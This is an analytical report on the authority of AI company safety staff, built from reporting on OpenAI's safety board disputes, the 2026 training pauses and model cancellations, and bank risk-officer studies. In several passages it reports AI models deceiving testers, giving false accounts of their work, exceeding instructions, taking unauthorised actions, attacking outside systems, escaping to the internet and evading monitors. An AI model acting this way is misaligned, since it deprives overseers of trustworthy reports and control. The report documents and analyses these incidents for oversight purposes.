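In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review AI systems before release. That winter Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. If Toner is right, Altman misinformed the directors. It is less clear whether OpenAI released the other two enhancements before the safety board approved them.

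Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 on people in India, through its Bing search engine, without completing the required safety review. Accounts differ on OpenAI's role. Madhyamam, drawing on an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi summarises Hagey's reporting and writes that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, allowed it. If Microsoft acted alone, a safety officer with a veto inside OpenAI might not have been able to stop the test, because Microsoft controlled the product.

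OpenAI's directors learned of "the breach" in India by accident, when an employee pulled Tasha McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about it, according to passages from The New Yorker quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Altman hadn't mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said it was "just kind of completely ignored".

The evidence is strongest for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, because a witness described what happened under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 for allegedly betraying its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said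 no when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Hagey's account identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and adds that OpenAI's head lawyer denied having said it could skip the board.

The false statement about the lawyers matters more for a safety officer's power than the decision to skip the review, because an officer who believes the lawyers have approved an exemption has little reason to argue about it. Skipping the review may have been defensible. thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, calls that decision "not crazy" and objects to the false statement.

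Musk's side also called David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, and paid him $1,500 an hour. He testified that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and misleading people about whether it needed one, even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Schizer assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts. OpenAI replied more broadly that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

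A model formally needed the Deployment Safety Board's approval, which gave the board something close to a veto. The board could not use that power when nobody submitted the model to it.

### The directors who fired the chief executive

OpenAI's directors had more power than any safety officer because they could dismiss Altman. In November 2023 four of them dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner, one of the four, later said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". She said the four had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about her account.

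Safety was only part of the dispute. thezvi argues that the directors were responding to ordinary misconduct by Altman as chief executive, and that his allies invented the story of a revolt by people worried about AI risk. In thezvi's view, the worst allegation was that Altman told Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board. McCauley had not said this. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, so even this quarrel began over safety, though not over a decision about a model.

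Altman's dismissal lasted only days. The directors said little in public, which thezvi attributes largely to a wish to protect Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against him. They asked her to take over without telling her why they had fired him. She turned against them, the staff rebelled, and Altman came back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all left the board.

Directors are normally harder to remove than employees, but in this case the chief executive got his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. They had the formal authority to fire him but not enough support to keep him out. A board that tried to reverse a launch might face the same problem if the staff wanted the launch and the board couldn't explain its reasons.

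Rosie Campbell, who stayed at OpenAI after the episode and worked on preparing for highly advanced AI, testified that she was concerned because the new directors didn't have the same kind of safety experience. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

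In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team had no say over releases. It needed computing power to test its ideas, and OpenAI's leaders decided how much it got.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team who said it never received anything close to that share. Researchers could ask for more computing power between quarterly budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals. Murati was involved in the decisions, yet she later testified that Altman had misled her about a safety review, so OpenAI's leaders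 don't divide neatly into a safety camp and a commercial one.

According to The New Yorker, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Four people who worked on or with the team said it actually received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI reserved better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

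The size of the shortfall depends on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. If the promise meant 5% a year of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company's total then doubled, the team's share would have been 2.5% of the new total. Getting 1% to 2% would still have been too little, but by much less than the 20% figure suggests. The vague wording also left Leike without a precise number to hold the company to.

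Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work at the company. According to the sources, he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. One source disagreed about the cause and said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If most of the sources are right, the team's real authority depended heavily on Sutskever's standing with the chief executive.

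Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that he also urged his remaining colleagues to change the culture. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to focus more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

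### Tests that had to fit a launch date

OpenAI launched GPT-4o a few days before Leike resigned. Safety staff had to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risk on the model, and the leadership had already chosen a launch date in May. The company invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed up the tests to meet that date, and one of the three said "We basically failed at the process," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

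An OpenAI spokesperson admitted that the GPT-4o launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company hadn't cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. In a report carried by the Sun Journal, an anonymous representative of the preparedness team said that the team had done the tests in one week and that this was long enough, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team was rethinking its whole approach.

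Nobody has reported that the preparedness team found a serious danger in GPT-4o or asked for a delay. OpenAI said the model scored no higher than "medium", a level at which the framework of the time allowed release. A week of testing may also be enough if staff have already tested a very similar version and left a wide safety margin. Whether this was a defeat for the team therefore depends on what it might have found with more time, which outsiders can't know.

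Still, the order of events put the preparedness team in a weak position. Under the original framework, its power came from producing the test scores, and a fixed launch date limited how much evidence it could gather. It would also have had to deliver any bad news to colleagues who had already planned a launch party. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before GPT-4o launched, so if he is right, the problem wasn't limited to one launch.

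Similar complaints arose in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. Testers had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release, according to a Windows Central summary. One source said the process had become less thorough. There was also criticism that OpenAI was reckless to want models out faster because demand had grown. The testers spoke anonymously, and the reports don't mention them having any power to change a launch date.

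OpenAI told Obsolete that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that the description of reduced testing wasn't fair, pointing to the new version of its Preparedness Framework, published that week. Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, because automated tests can cover in hours what used to take people weeks. But some tests are still slow, such as giving a model extra training in dangerous subjects like bioengineering and then testing it to find out what a determined attacker could achieve. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noted that the new framework dropped a promise to do this kind of testing.

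OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before it published the tool's safety report, so outsiders couldn't use the report to argue for delaying the launch. The company had no head of preparedness that April, so no single officer had the job of insisting on more time.

### Departures with other causes

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. AGI means AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of work. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its work to other departments. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. He also disagreed with Altman about China. He favoured cooperation on safety and thought rivalry would encourage companies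 to cut corners.

The adviser's departure is evidence about how much OpenAI valued advice on long-term readiness. None of these events was a dispute over a particular model, and in his role he had no obvious way to stop a model's release. Campbell, who was on the same team, testified that OpenAI offered team members the chance to find other jobs at the company. She left because she saw no opportunity to do the work she wanted to do, and said OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without that work. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that commercial AI products need a lot of computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

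Dario Amodei's departure in 2020 had larger consequences, because he went on to found Anthropic with several colleagues. While OpenAI was negotiating a deal with Microsoft, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. Altman agreed to the top one, a clause requiring OpenAI to stop competing with another developer that was close to AGI and help it instead. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, which undermined that clause. According to The New Yorker, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Much of the story comes from the notes and recollections of Amodei, who now runs a rival company.

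Ryan Beiermeister's case is closer to an overruling, although it concerns sexual content rather than catastrophic risk. In October 2025 Altman announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, opposed it. TechSpot, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

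Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The order of events is weak evidence, because an executive who opposes a product can also be guilty of misconduct. But colleagues saw an executive object to one of Altman's plans and lose her job within months. Some of them may have become more cautious about objecting, even if the company's explanation is true.

Most of the other safety staff who left OpenAI in 2026 had no recorded dispute over a release. They include Chloé Bakalar, who led work on ethics, according to TNW. Counting these departures as defeats for safety would require guessing why they left.

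### Why the known disputes are a biased sample

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms gave departing employees a strong reason to stay silent. They had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or acknowledge that this clause existed. If they broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Employees also heard that they would forfeit this equity if they refused to sign.

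Vox reported the terms in May 2024, around the time of Leike's resignation. Altman replied that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing its paperwork, and that former employees worried about their agreements could contact him. But such a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. The people who spoke to Kahn about Superalignment insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. Some disputes before 2024 in which safety staff were overruled may therefore never have become public.

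Safety staff's victories are even less likely to become public than their defeats. A safety officer who gets a launch postponed by a month has no reason to resign, and the company may never announce the original date. Suppose that safety staff object to 20 launches and win 15 of those disputes. If the victories stay private and two of the five defeats leak, the public hears of only two disputes, both of which the staff lost, even though they won three quarters of the time.

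In OpenAI's early days, its executives discussed getting governments to compete to fund the company, an idea insiders called the "countries plan". The company dropped it after several employees talked about quitting, a victory that became public only because reporters looked into it years later. One insider who had opposed the plan thought Altman was swayed more by the prospect of losing staff than by the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman has said the proposal wasn't serious. If the insider is right, the employees had the kind of leverage that economic theory predicts for people whose resignations would hurt the company. Leike's resignation didn't save his team, but by then OpenAI was much larger and its leaders may have found individual researchers easier to replace.

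The people who describe these disputes also have their own motives. Murati runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Musk owns another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* pointed out that Musk could benefit if the lawsuit held back OpenAI's commercial ambitions. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Murati's testimony still deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation, because she risked prosecution if she lied and Hagey had reported much the same story a year earlier. But Murati was probably one of Hagey's sources, so the two accounts may not be independent.

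The trial was also a poor source of evidence about how OpenAI made its safety decisions. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The lawyers used the episodes involving the safety board mainly to attack Altman's honesty, and had little reason to ask how often the board had stopped a release.

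Most of the known cases are from OpenAI, partly because it has received so much scrutiny. Musk's lawsuit put its former executives and directors under oath, and The New Yorker's investigation drew on more than 100 interviews. Less has been revealed about safety disputes at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so the shorter list of known defeats there doesn't mean that their safety officers have more power. In April 2025, for example, Google still hadn't published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on the market. Safety staff may have objected and been overruled, or nobody at Google may have objected.

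Safety staff don't always know when a company has bypassed them. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that they could never really tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it.

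## Releases and training runs that were held back

OpenAI and Anthropic held back a model or a training run at least seven times in 2026. Safety staff may have caused some of these delays, but a chief executive may also want a delay, and an accident or a government may make one hard to avoid.

| Case in 2026 | What the company held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | General release | Until June, when a model of the same class came out with safeguards | Hacking ability |
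| OpenAI training, summer | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks; one large run until 28 August | Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic training, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| Astra, August | Some development, and release | Four weeks from first finding to first release | Possible Critical hacking ability |
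| OpenAI training, September | Training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | Cancelled | Deception and exceeding its instructions |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Start of training | At least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

### Astra, from the first finding to release

OpenAI was already slowing its research when it got its test results on Astra. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once that work was secure enough. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which included some of Astra's training, also followed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton of OpenAI's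 technical staff told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it announced this the next day. Work on Astra now had to meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring whenever the model acted as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of tasks were still paused and that safety and alignment work would move to the new environments first. It also disclosed the two-week training pause, which was already over.

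Further tests strengthened the case for a Critical rating. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff suspected it might have seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. It also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

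On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and declared the safeguards sufficient. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

OpenAI released the model two days later. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Access to its most advanced hacking abilities remained more restricted.

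Releasing Astra still meant accepting a substantial residual risk. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over the reasoning it wrote out, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. However, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. A cautious head of preparedness and an eager chief executive could interpret these results differently, and under OpenAI's rules the chief executive's judgment prevails.

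### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described this as a commitment to pause, while Axios described it as a requirement to slow down. OpenAI's actions were closer to slowing down, because some of Astra's training and testing continued through August under the new controls.

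OpenAI could defend this by arguing that the rule applies when a model reaches Critical, and that in early August it knew only that Astra might have done so. On this reading, it acted more than three weeks before it had to. It could also argue that it had specified safeguards, since it listed stricter controls in the same announcement as its finding, and so could continue any work that met them.

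The first defence would reward slow testing, because if uncertainty suspends the rule, a company can keep developing a model for as long as its evaluators remain unsure. The second defence works better for security than for other safeguards. OpenAI didn't set out how a Critical model had to be protected against both misuse and its own misbehaviour until 1 September, when it also announced that Astra's protections were good enough. It didn't publish a pass mark either, so outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% met a standard set in advance or the company decided it was acceptable after seeing the result.

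So OpenAI narrowed the rule in practice, without first changing its text, from halting development to halting only the parts that failed the new controls. The narrower rule may well be more sensible, because a complete halt could have stopped work on the safeguards and the tests that confirmed the rating. But the narrower rule also gives a safety officer less leverage. An order to halt everything leaves little to negotiate, whereas under the narrower rule staff have to decide task by task what is secure enough to continue.

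The rule may also have applied too late. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that experts suspected OpenAI had already passed its own internal limits. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its earlier models no higher than High for hacking. If the experts were right, the rating was too low, and an officer with a veto tied to the Critical threshold would have had no reason to use it.

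OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. A model that fails is stopped by default, so anyone who wants to use it has to argue for an exception. This helps safety staff, but how much depends on who sets the pass mark and who can grant exceptions, which OpenAI's overview doesn't specify.

### Who slowed Astra down?

OpenAI used "we" throughout its announcements about Astra. Neither the August statements nor the two published around the launch mention the Safety Advisory Group, which should have made a recommendation to Altman or his delegate.

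Altman publicly supported the decision, writing on X that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that the industry should start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing across companies and countries. If the chief executive and the chief scientist both wanted to slow down, the safety staff didn't need a veto, though they may first have persuaded one or both of them.

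The best evidence of the safety staff's influence is that OpenAI disclosed an uncertain test result within a day. The framework would have allowed a reluctant chief executive to ask for another round of testing before telling anyone. The published threshold probably helped, because anyone who wanted to ignore the result would have had to explain to colleagues why it didn't matter.

Outside pressure was also strong. B360 Nepal reported that more than 1,000 technology workers had signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta urging a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. The Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, so OpenAI had reason to show that it could restrain itself. But a White House official told Axios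 that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which is evidence that the government did not order the delay.

The Hugging Face attack probably explains the training pause, which followed it directly. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it agreed that the attack had made them more urgent. The test results better explain the delay to Astra's release, since Astra was not involved in the attack. In neither case is a safety officer known to have stopped a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

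OpenAI hasn't published what the slowdown cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that excludes the delayed research and sales. The company's revenue was more than $750 million a week, or about $3 billion over the four weeks between the finding and the release. If the delay cost it 5% of that, a figure chosen only for illustration, it lost about $150 million. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at what it called "significant compute cost". Unlike the cost of a delay, that expense continues for as long as the model is on sale.

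### The committee's record

If safety staff had objected to Astra and been overruled, the Safety and Security Committee could have helped them. OpenAI's announcements don't mention the committee, so they don't show whether it approved the model or saw the evidence before the launch. The framework didn't require the committee's approval.

In 2024 OpenAI reported that its Safety and Security Committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI didn't say whether the directors had asked for changes.

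In November 2025 the Associated Press asked the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, about its power. Fortune (2025), which carried the interview, described a four-person panel with authority to halt releases. In the version published by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, Kolter described a milder power, saying the committee could "request delays" until certain conditions were met. A request is weaker than an order if management can refuse it, though a chief executive would take a risk by refusing his own directors. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power.

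Kolter may have had good reasons not to disclose any delay. Naming a delayed model could reveal a company secret, and executives might share less with directors who discuss disagreements in the press. But people outside the company can't be reassured by a delay they don't know about, and a future safety officer can't cite it as a precedent. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, was cautiously optimistic about Kolter but warned that the committee's commitments might be "just words on paper".

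Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release. He is a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under human control, and later advised the US government on testing AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he is a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

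In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, which he called subjective estimates. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

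Given these views, Christiano is more likely than most directors to take a safety officer's warning seriously, and he is better able to check it. The directors will therefore probably depend less on the chief executive's interpretation of the test results. But Christiano is only one member of the committee, and he still needs to receive the evidence before a launch.

He also wrote in his statement that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the SSC's use of its power remains unproven. OpenAI could provide evidence without revealing technical secrets, for example by publishing each year how many releases the committee reviewed beforehand and how many it delayed.

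### The second training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

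Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found several ways out, and staff fixed the flaws. OpenAI published the results on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not dispute the restart beforehand.

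The incident is enough to explain this pause. The pause may have begun with the 30-minute alarm procedure that OpenAI had introduced in August, though who ordered the pause is not reported. If it did begin that way, safety staff used a real power to delay training. Keeping frontier training off for 11 days would still have needed support from the company's leaders.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of the safety staff's influence. The model had caused no known accident. It wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs by itself and gave up on them less often, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

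In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its instructions without checking with the user, and used outside tools and services when that could be risky. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." A model that stops to ask permission too often is less useful, so someone had to decide how much overstepping to tolerate, which the framework's list of thresholds did not specify.

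Jain probably supported the cancellation, since a company that had overruled its safety chief would be unlikely to have her explain the decision in public. It is less clear whether she had to overcome opposition to it.

Altman had reasons of his own to cancel. Earlier that month he had joined Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on AI agents that escape control, and Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. All this would have made it especially awkward to release a model that OpenAI's own researchers had found deceptive. Customers also dislike software that misreports its work.

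OpenAI had ways to reduce the loss. It launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, Wheatley (2026) presented Sol as close to Astra in performance. The earlier GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. OpenAI also hoped to build future models on the same base model, which would save part of the cost of training it. A safety officer can more easily win an argument over a release when the model is not the company's only new product.

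Internal emails could show how much Jain's view mattered. If product managers had proposed launching the model with extra monitoring, and Jain had refused while Altman was undecided, the cancellation would clearly show Jain's authority. If everyone had looked at the results and agreed within an hour to cancel, the safety staff's main contribution would have been the tests. These would still have been valuable, since without them OpenAI would probably have launched the model.

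### Anthropic's restrictions and delays

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI later found, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

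The restriction lasted about two months in its strictest form. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who shares release decisions with the chief executive, probably approved the restriction, but the chief executive may not have needed persuading. Anthropic had a strong interest in avoiding a major attack by one of its customers. Limited access also let it demonstrate the model to organisations that might later pay for it. Government pressure is a weaker explanation for the original decision. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes regulatory scrutiny as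 a response to the model's capabilities, and the Pentagon still affirmed a ban on it in September.

Anthropic's training pause that summer had little to do with its written rules. In mid-August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. The two statements are compatible, because a company can pause without being obliged to. But a Responsible Scaling Officer who wanted the pause would have had to argue from the incidents, because the company's policy committed it to delay only in narrow situations.

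In the last case, Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

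This delay is the clearest example of a chief executive choosing to slow down. Amodei announced it himself, and no published rule required it. Outside pressure may have contributed. METR had criticised Anthropic's risk report earlier that month, and the company had then announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The RSO may also have asked for the delay.

The six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone them by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company can keep finding better training methods and apply them when the large run starts. The estimate covers only timing, and six weeks of security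 work could still be worthwhile if it makes the next model safer to train.

A chief executive who voluntarily delays training can end the delay whenever he likes, unless someone else has to agree. If the security work is unfinished in January and Amodei wants to begin training anyway, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could refuse, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the joint approval in its policy gives the RSO a veto.

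## Statistical studies of chief risk officers in banks

The pauses of 2026 can't show whether a more powerful safety officer makes a company safer, because there are only a few AI companies to compare and most of their disputes are private. Banks provide better evidence, because large US banks have to publish a good deal about their senior executives and the financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all of them at about the same time. A bank's chief risk officer tries to limit the risks that lenders and traders take, often against the wishes of colleagues whose bonuses depend on those risks. If powerful risk officers protect a company, the banks that had them before the crisis should have lost less. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015) reviews research on this question. The research grew out of a common view that weak governance and risk management had helped to cause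 the crisis.

### The risk officer's rank and pay

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. The Journal of Finance published the paper in 2013. The two economists went through company filings for 1994 to 2009 and built a Risk Management Index from six facts about each bank:

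- whether it had an officer responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the person's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board committee responsible for risk included an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

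They used a statistical method to combine the six, giving the most weight to the facts that tend to go together, so they didn't have to decide which mattered most. They left out the risk officer's shares and options because someone with a lot of variable pay may have little reason to restrain the traders. OpenAI's head of preparedness has a similar problem, since the advertised pay included equity.

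Banks appointed risk officers faster than they gave them power. Of the banks studied, 40% had a risk officer in 1994 and all had one by 2008, but only about a third then had one among their five highest-paid executives.

Ellul and Yerramilli were mainly interested in very large losses, which they measured by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days (12 or 13 days a year). The average fall was 4.7%. When a bank's index was 0.28 higher than usual for that bank (one standard deviation across the sample), the average fall in the following year was about 4.1%.

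The study also compared banks during the crisis, using each bank's index from 2005 and 2006. Banks with an index 0.28 higher had annual share returns about nine percentage points better in 2007 and 2008, and their bad loans were smaller by about half a percent of their assets. JPMorgan Chase, which scored 1.18, and Citigroup, which scored 0.48 and needed a government rescue, fit the pattern. Wachovia fits less well, because it scored 0.83, well above the average, and still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

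Many of the pay figures are estimates. Companies have to disclose pay only for their top five executives, and the risk officer was in that group in only about a fifth of the yearly records. For most of the others, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-highest-paid executive. They argue that this assumption makes the index less likely to show an effect, because the officer's real pay was probably lower.

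A bigger problem for judging the officer's own power is that the index combines measures of the officer and the board. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two, the risk officer's relative pay mainly accounted for the better profits during the crisis. The quality of the board committee accounted for most of the difference in bad loans, share returns and very large losses. Over the longer period, neither was significantly related to very large losses when they compared each bank only with itself. The evidence is therefore stronger for the benefits of strong risk management as a whole than for those of a strong risk officer.

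### Reporting to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at whom the risk officer reported to in 372 US banks in 2006 and followed the banks' share prices from July 2007 to December 2008. Having the risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to returns, so senior rank alone didn't seem to help.

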